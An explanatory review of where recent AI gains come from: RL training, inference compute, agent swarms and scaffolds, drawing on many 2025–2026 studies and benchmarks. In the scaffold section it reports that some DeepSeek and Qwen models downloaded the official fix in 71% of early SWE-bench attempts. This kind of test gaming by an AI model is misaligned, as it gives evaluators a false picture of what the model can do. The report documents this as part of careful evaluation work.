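Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models trained by RL with the same models before that training. They sampled many answers to each problem and calculated pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k with a large k approximates the share of problems a model can solve at all.

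RL made the models more accurate on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew. This held in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. The starting models also gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote, which suggests that RL did not introduce them.

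An invented example shows how both results can be true. Before RL, a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, while its pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that pass@k overstates the ability of base models, which often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems that the base model solved. The sample is small, but their coding results support the same conclusion, and it is hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

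Other replies concern how long and how well the RL was done. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range of solvable problems can shrink early in training and expand later, once training turns to promising tokens that were unlikely at first. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current methods mostly preserve what the base model could already solve, and doubts that RL could draw advanced reasoning out of a model as weak as GPT-2. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle view that RL sharpens skills the base model already has and may unlock new ones near the edge of its competence.

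Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to move that edge deliberately. They found the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary RL. After three such rounds, pass@256 was an average of 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The new methods came from the stronger model, though, and RL made them reliable. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding that models can learn new reasoning by distillation.

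The distinction matters less for agents than for mathematics problems. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it finishes about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts. If RL raises each step to 99%, it finishes 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but no practical number of retries would have completed the task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) likewise argues that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of computation at inference time could reach before, including many of METR's. Yue and colleagues tested short, self-contained problems, and name longer training and multi-turn interaction with environments as possible ways past the limit.

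Ord suspects that RL mainly improves the skills that laboratories choose to train, whereas pretraining on the whole internet taught models many skills that nobody had planned. The flat trend on WeirdML, a coding test unlike the usual RL tasks, fits that suspicion. However, He and colleagues found that more varied practice improved their software and app agents even on repositories and apps absent from training, so the skills transfer at least between environments of the same kind.

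### Can compute predict the gains?

Dario Amodei's claim that RL performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training time now has some public support. In October 2025, a team mostly from Meta and US universities fitted a curve to RL training of language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. Their formula for the pass rate R after compute C is

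R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for R_max, 10,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 2 for B, going from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 12 points, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. The next doubling adds about 6 points and the one after that about 2. In the middle of the curve, each doubling adds about the same amount, as Amodei says, but with a fixed model and fixed training data the gains then shrink toward zero.

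Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that the performance ceiling depended on the training recipe. In an early version, calculating the network's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that led on small compute budgets fell behind on large ones. A larger model passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute, so better pretraining and more RL reinforce each other.

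These experiments did not involve long agent tasks. A study by He and colleagues did, but it mostly measured the effect of data. They also calculated how a laboratory should divide its budget between environments, tasks, attempts and a bigger model. They found that this division made training up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as only making more attempts.

Google DeepMind tested predictability over a wider range, but on two video games with small networks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small runs to choose the model size and settings for runs with up to 100 times more compute, and to predict their results. Raw game scores were a poor guide, so they gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, based on which agent scored higher on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 Elo points in one game and 241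 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that lead beats the agent trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five. But in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

RL may still give lower returns than other uses of compute. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI replies that he read the slopes off a few points on OpenAI's charts, and that a better training recipe can change the slope a lot. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with their recipe as with a standard one.

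### How GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before it. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5's final training run than on GPT-4.5's.

Until 2024, laboratories typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. New reasoning methods then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, and the new methods could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Tripling the later training was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining,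 at a hundredth of the cost.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model enough RL to make up the difference in compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for the necessary experiments. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI's total compute budget for research and development still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

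Gains from RL that needed little extra compute could not last long. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch cites, it matches pretraining compute in eight months. After that, scaling RL further greatly increases total compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

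Amodei has described RL as "a new type of scaling" added to the training process. That seems right for the period since o1, as OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Using RL this way was a change of method, and at first it was a much cheaper way to improve a model than more pretraining. But it required no new architecture and relied mostly on existing algorithms. Khatri and colleagues built their best recipe entirely from methods that others had published.

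Pretraining used text that people had already written, whereas RL needs environments and reliable graders that someone has to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more of them. Extra chips don't directly remove that bottleneck.

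## How much of the gain comes from spending more computation on each task?

A lab can also use spare chips after training, by running the finished model for longer on each task. On three tests that Toby Ord analysed, this extra inference compute produced between 63% and 92% of the measured gain in one of the first reasoning models. But the model could use the extra compute only because reinforcement learning (RL) had trained it to, so training also contributed to the gain.

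The simplest way to use more computation on a task is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. Generating ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times as much computation. An agent can also take more steps, for example by rerunning the tests after every edit.

A user can instead run the same task several times and keep the best result. If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts and its failures are independent, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy when a test suite can check the output but hard when the output is a market analysis. Finally, a user can run a swarm, in which many agents work on a task in parallel and exchange messages.

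### Ord's exchange rate

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics contest for school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute spent on RL, the other against the compute spent on answering. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the slopes. A hundredfold rise in inference compute took accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold rise in RL compute took it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so his reading amounts to

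score = constant + s × log₁₀(inference compute) + (s / 2) × log₁₀(RL compute)

with s at about 30 points. If inference compute rises k-fold, the score rises by s × log₁₀ k. RL compute has to rise k²-fold to add as much:

| Rise in inference compute | Rise in RL compute for the same gain |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 10-fold |
| 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

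Ord uses the last row to compare RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's rule, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to give the same gain. No single test could show this, because three steps of 30 points would cover almost the whole scale, and Ord expects both straight lines to be the middle of S-shaped curves.

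The figure of 10,000 depends on the RL slope being exactly half. The rounded end points give a slope of 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute, which lowers the figure to about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart fits the larger figure better, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord did not know how much RL compute went into training GPT-5. Successive models also improve in ways unrelated to RL, which would make RL look more effective than it was.

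Even at this rate, scaling RL added little to total training compute at first. If OpenAI's RL compute rose from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, its total training compute rose by only 9%, and every user got a gain equivalent to using three times as many tokens. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, another tenfold rise in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had matched its pretraining compute.

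Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap RL scaling was nearly over and that inference was the remaining way to scale compute. In a November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. His assumption that pretraining had stalled is now out of date, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly in 2026.

### Dividing the credit

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, also from October 2025, Ord tried to separate how much of the gain from the first wave of reasoning models came from RL training and how much from longer reasoning. He drew a line through Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several reasoning lengths, then added Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumes was the base model for 3.7, to the same chart. The gap between 3.6 and the line shows how much better the RL-trained model does with the same number of tokens. He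 credits the rest of the gain to longer reasoning, which was up to 30 times as long.

| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier tested Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning turned off and attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning. Ord points out that even with reasoning off, 3.7 wrote answers about twice as long as those of 3.6, so their comparison attributed some of the effect of length to RL.

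Ord's split depends on the order of counting, as in the invented table of old and new designs at small and large scale. He counts RL first, at a fixed length, and then counts length. But RL also taught the model to use long chains of thought productively, so the 28 points he credits to length on MATH required both. If the base model would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, the Shapley method would credit longer reasoning with 14 of the 34 points on MATH, or 41%, and with 31% and 46% of the gains on the other two tests. The true share probably lies between these figures and Ord's, because a base model can make some use of extra tokens.

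Using 30 times as many tokens is scaling, but the extra tokens could not have produced those gains before laboratories changed the training recipe. The gains therefore depend on both scaling and design. The evidence is also limited to one pair of models and three sets of short questions, none of them an agent task.

### How long the cost lasts

Ord worries about inference scaling because users pay for it on every task, whereas a laboratory pays for training once. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

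If an agent can first do a job for $50,000, the same job would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one. Epoch attributes the falling cost to cheaper chips, models that reason more concisely, small models that imitate large ones, and more efficient inference methods such as sparse attention. It warns that these small models do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere.

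These arguments are compatible. Ord describes what the best available result costs when a laboratory first achieves it, and Epoch describes what that same result costs later. If the best agents keep improving partly by using more compute per task, each new best result can be expensive even as earlier results become cheap to reproduce.

Epoch also doubts Ord's estimate of how much RL compute is needed to match a given increase in inference compute. It objects to slopes read off OpenAI's charts, but Ord's November version had already answered part of this objection. That version includes a labelled copy of the o1 charts, which confirms that both axes span a hundredfold range. Epoch's stronger point is that a better training recipe can steepen the RL line. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o1, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute now takes 100 times more RL compute, rather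 than 10,000 times more. Khatri and colleagues got their steeper slope at far smaller scale. Only RL curves from a frontier laboratory could settle this, and laboratories keep them confidential.

Later evidence shows that using more compute at inference still improves performance substantially. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some models now keep improving beyond the largest amount of compute they used on any task in training. For example, a model limited to a million tokens per task in training might do better with ten million, reaching a level of performance it never reached in training. Tillman thinks this is a recent development and that laboratories are still learning to exploit it.

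### What $10,000 buys

METR tested how much progress an agent makes on a research problem as spending increases. In July 2026 it proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and skilled people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight graphics chips as fast as possible. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 86 seconds in March 2026, and the agents started from that record. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Each agent had 32 chips, five days and up to $10,000, and most of the money went on experiments rather than tokens.

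GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. They only found changes that looked better by chance, and the gains vanished when METR reran them. Four newer models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The figures depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
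| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's middle estimate is that people would gain about 4% for $10,000. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People's gains have risen in proportion to the money spent, at least over the past year or so of the contest. The newer agents gained roughly a fixed amount each time spending doubled, so each extra dollar bought less. METR suspects that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, in which case a second run would mostly find the same ones.

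The comparison between models shows how much training matters. With the same budget and scaffold, GPT-5 gained nothing from $10,000 of computation, while GPT-5.5 was still improving after thousands of dollars. This result comes from one optimisation problem, and stronger models have since replaced all those tested.

### Swarms

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, an online forum discussion in February 2026, Ord acknowledged that researchers might find something new to scale. Swarms of agents are one candidate. A few months later, Ord counted two large and very capable swarms from OpenAI, one made up of 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately. Many people also credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

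Ord regards swarms as another form of inference scaling. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports his main finding, that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so in principle they could finish in half the time. Ord measures the loss with an exponent λ, which economists also use for the way people in large teams get in each other's way:

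equivalent tokens for one agent = N^λ × tokens per agent

Here N is the number of agents. Using ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for any number of agents, 1,000 agents would use 1,000 times as many tokens as one agent but perform like a single agent given 27 to 125 times as many. A buyer who needs results quickly might still choose the 1,000 agents, since the single agent would take 27 to 125 times as long.

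Swarms may do better on very long tasks, where a single agent fills its context window and has to summarise its history. Ord expects a single agent's returns to worsen at that point, but the usual curves stop too early to show this. Swarms also rely on summaries, however, because ten agents that have each written 900,000 tokens can't read one another's work in full.

The order of steps also limits how much time extra agents can save. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. In a hypothetical task of 100 one-hour steps, 20 of which must happen one after another, one agent would need 100 hours. Five agents might finish in 20 hours, but 1,000 agents could not finish any faster.

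Agents can also fail to share what they know. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, describe an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a joint decision. The evidence available to all four pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, whereas a single agent with all the evidence almost always did. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and Azhar and Warren say nobody knows why. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* also disputes the common assumption that more agents are better, since one error can spread through a whole workflow.

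The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Ord. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that parallel agents mostly make work faster, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He cites OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. That works out at about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. This is weak evidence about swarms, because the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, and researchers use tokens for much else. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like.

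Ord and Naam agree that adding agents brings diminishing returns, but they disagree about how fast the returns diminish. This matters little for ten agents but a great deal for a million. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show which of them is right, since one agent might have solved the problem with the same number of tokens, given much more time.

A swarm could still count as a new design if its gains came from a clever division of labour. Mollick (2026), a business-school professor, had expected people to have to design that division themselves, much as they build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, he says he now thinks he was wrong, because newer models have learned to organise groups of agents on their own. He relies on experience with recent products rather than a controlled test, but that experience suggests that better training and more compute replaced a structure engineers had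 expected to build by hand.

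## How much does the software around the model contribute?

Engineers also build structure by hand in the scaffold, the software around the model. Every agent needs some scaffolding, but in the best-controlled tests of 2026, strong models did about as well in a bare loop as in an elaborate product. Swapping one competent scaffold for another usually changed the pass rate by a few points, although it sometimes multiplied the cost. Some comparisons found gaps of 30 points or more, mostly where one scaffold suited the model or the test badly.

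### From a bare loop to a product

One of the smallest scaffolds in wide use, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, the shell. It adds each command's output to the history, and the attempt ends if the history outgrows the context window. It sends about 800 tokens of fixed text with every call, containing instructions and the tool's definition. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, counted about 16,600 tokens of such text in Claude Code.

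Claude Code needs the extra text because it has many more features. It has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. It prompts the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and it summarises earlier history when the context window fills up. The model can also start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps.

Some useful parts of a scaffold are hard to see. When a response from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode, an open-source rival, did not. In one set of 445 coding tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han think this explains much of why the model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds.

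### Swapping the scaffold and keeping the model

METR measures time horizons with its own scaffolds, and critics suspected that this made agents look weaker than they are. To check, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in its ReAct scaffold with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in its Triframe scaffold with GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and published the results in February 2026. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe calls the model several times before each action, with one call giving advice, several proposing actions and several rating the proposals.

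To check how much the results depended on chance, METR resampled its data many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse.

One limit of the test is that companies design Claude Code and Codex for use with a person who checks in on the work, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Another limit is that METR used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI trained for the Codex scaffold. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon, but a doubling would still equal about four months of progress at the recent rate.

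*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 570 cases, with no clear difference between the makers' scaffolds and a generic one for Claude, GPT and Qwen models. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its maker's scaffold, while GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 6.8 points lower in its own.

Liu and Han tested seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most studies lack. They cut off internet access because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning an identical setup, while changing the model changed 26%.

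Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of those 45 tasks in three runs of Claude Code. It passed 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. A set of 45 tasks is too small to detect modest differences, but on the larger set the gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averaged 0.2 points across four models. Claude Opus 5 also stayed within one task of its usual score when Claude Code ran without its file-editing tools, without the shell, or in a release from a year earlier.

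Several other studies varied both models and scaffolds. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) used difficult professional tasks, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled many benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks.

| Study and measure | Effect of the model | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han: hard tasks whose outcome changes | 26% | 13%, the same as a rerun |
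| *Agents' Last Exam*: gap between best and worst | 16.8 points | 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*: gap in raw score | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Dan and colleagues: variation in outcomes explained | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The figures in the model column depend on which models each study includes. *Agents' Last Exam* compares twelve, from Grok 4.3 at 4.3% to GPT-5.5 at 21.1%, and two models released in the same month would differ less. Averages also hide some bad pairings of model and scaffold. In the study by Dan and colleagues, two models' scores varied by less than 2 points across scaffolds, but Inkling's varied by 7.5.

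### What a scaffold costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax's M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. With Qwen, the tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold, from roughly 28,000 in Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode.

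That ratio probably overstates the difference. Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or 750 tokens a turn. Even mini-SWE-agent sends more fixed text than that with every call, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of the history that a scaffold resends. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and the third scaffold, OpenHands, both count the resent text, and their totals differed by only 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other.

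Liu and Han calculated the cost of their runs from the token counts and each vendor's price list, including discounts for cached text. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. A small scaffold isn't always cheap. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in the smallest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends the history.

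### Where the scaffold made a large difference

The evidence that scaffolds matter comes largely from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs the same models in several scaffolds. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 cases, mostly from HAL, in which the same model had been tested on the same benchmark in two scaffolds. The median gap between the two scores was 16 points. The largest gap was for OpenAI's o4-mini at a low reasoning setting, which solved 6% of a set of software repairs in HAL's general-purpose scaffold and 54% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such repairs.

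In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared both accuracy and cost in the HAL data. In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch would lower the price as much as two years of progress. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

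CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, shows how uneven these gains are. HAL had tested models on it with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025 Nicholas Carlini, an outside contributor, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, and the score rose from 42% to 78%. The HAL team's post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives the same comparison for older models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how part of the team later corrected errors in the benchmark and removed shortcuts.

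| Model | CORE-Agent | Maker's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Corrected benchmark | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% |

Donahue concluded from the original scores that every generation of Claude does better in Claude Code, but left out Opus 4.1, which did worse there. On the corrected benchmark, the 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 fell to 8 points, or three tasks out of 39. Even that gap may not come from the software alone, because the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 did very badly in CORE-Agent but scored 85% in OpenCode, which has no special connection to OpenAI, so most of its 44-point gap reflects how poorly CORE-Agent suits that model.

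*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports large effects from an experiment designed to measure them. The study tested five models on 139 general-assistant questions that require web searches and files, with three attempts at each. It compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds. In one, a planner divides the task, an actor does the work and a rater reviews it. In the other, the model writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

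The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault between Anthropic's service and the test program cut short. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gap combines the effects of structure and tools. Starace also turned reasoning off to save money. A model with no chain of thought may gain more from a separate planning step than one that can plan as it reasons, which could help explain why METR found no benefit from Claude Code's more elaborate design.

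### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference between these findings comes from the quality of the weaker scaffold in each comparison. Most of the HAL comparisons set a specialised scaffold against one general-purpose scaffold in which the model acts only by writing Python. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on that choice of baseline. METR compared only competent scaffolds, as did Liu and Han, and both found small gaps.

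A poor connection to the benchmark can also make a scaffold look weak. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

Specialised scaffolds may get part of their lead from being tuned to the benchmark. A scaffold for software repair comes with the right editing tools and a prompt that fits the benchmark, whereas with a general-purpose scaffold the model has to work these out itself. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some specialised scaffolds fit their benchmarks too closely to do well elsewhere. If so, their lead on those benchmarks is weak evidence that they would do better on new work.

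Software can also help a model work within a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens. The scaffold shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Current models have windows of 200,000 to a million tokens, so a typical software repair rarely needs such help. Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in mini-SWE-agent mostly on tasks that it also failed in the other scaffolds.

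Chance also inflates the gaps, especially when a study reports the distance between the best and worst of several scaffolds. If repeated runs of one setup vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest of five runs will differ by about 3.5 points on average. *OfficePrism* (2026) found a median range of 8.6 points across five scaffolds on office tasks. Chance could explain part of that range but probably not all of it.

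### Do better models need less scaffolding?

A stronger model may be able to do what the software around it used to do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and the best scaffold raised a weak model's score from 0.49 to 0.91. As the weaker model improved, there was less left to gain, and the scaffold risked spoiling answers that were already right.

Software repair shows the same trend over a longer period. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected SWE-bench Verified scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. On 391 tasks from the same benchmark, Opus 5.5 ranged only from 93.1% to 95.1% across Liu and Han's three scaffolds. In log-odds, which adjust for the limited room near 100%, the gap is 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Opus 5.5, about half as large. The comparison is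 rough because different teams reported the GPT-4o scores, using different scaffolds.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. No model came close to a perfect score. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Even for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks completed in full varied by 9 percentage points between scaffolds.

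Starace predicted the same pattern but found it only on the easier questions. On those, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Donahue found that gaps grew slightly with newer models, but this evidence is weaker because, for part of the data, Donahue compared each model's highest and lowest scores, and that difference tends to grow as more teams test a model.

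Scaffolds may help most on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, which would explain these results. As models improve, they stop needing scaffolds for old tasks but still benefit from them on harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly needed a special scaffold for software repair, yet a better scaffold nearly tripled its score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves, under a standard but unproven assumption about computational complexity, that a scaffold carrying out a search can do things that a model with only a short chain of thought cannot. Researchers also trained models without a scaffold to imitate models that had one. Models of the same size never quite caught up, but larger models and longer chains of thought, both of which scaling has supplied, narrowed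 the gap and sometimes closed it.

### Are agents a new, hybrid architecture?

Gary Marcus argues that Claude Code owes its success to rule-based code and not to scaling. His evidence is source code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Marcus calls such combinations of models and code neurosymbolic, a label he applies very broadly. He counts any model that calls code as relying on symbolic AI, and he puts DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaProof in the same class. He concludes that investors should reconsider where they put their money, because a little symbolic AI can do far more than scaling alone.

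Marcus is right that agents are hybrids. The shell, the compiler and the tests are conventional programs, and even mini-SWE-agent depends on them. Without test results, a model cannot reliably check whether its repair worked. So an agent does have a new architecture if the term includes the scaffold.

The hybrid design doesn't necessarily explain the recent gains. The ReAct loop dates from 2023 at the latest, and the shell is decades older. According to the survey, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, solved 76.8%. The scaffold stayed deliberately minimal, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the model.

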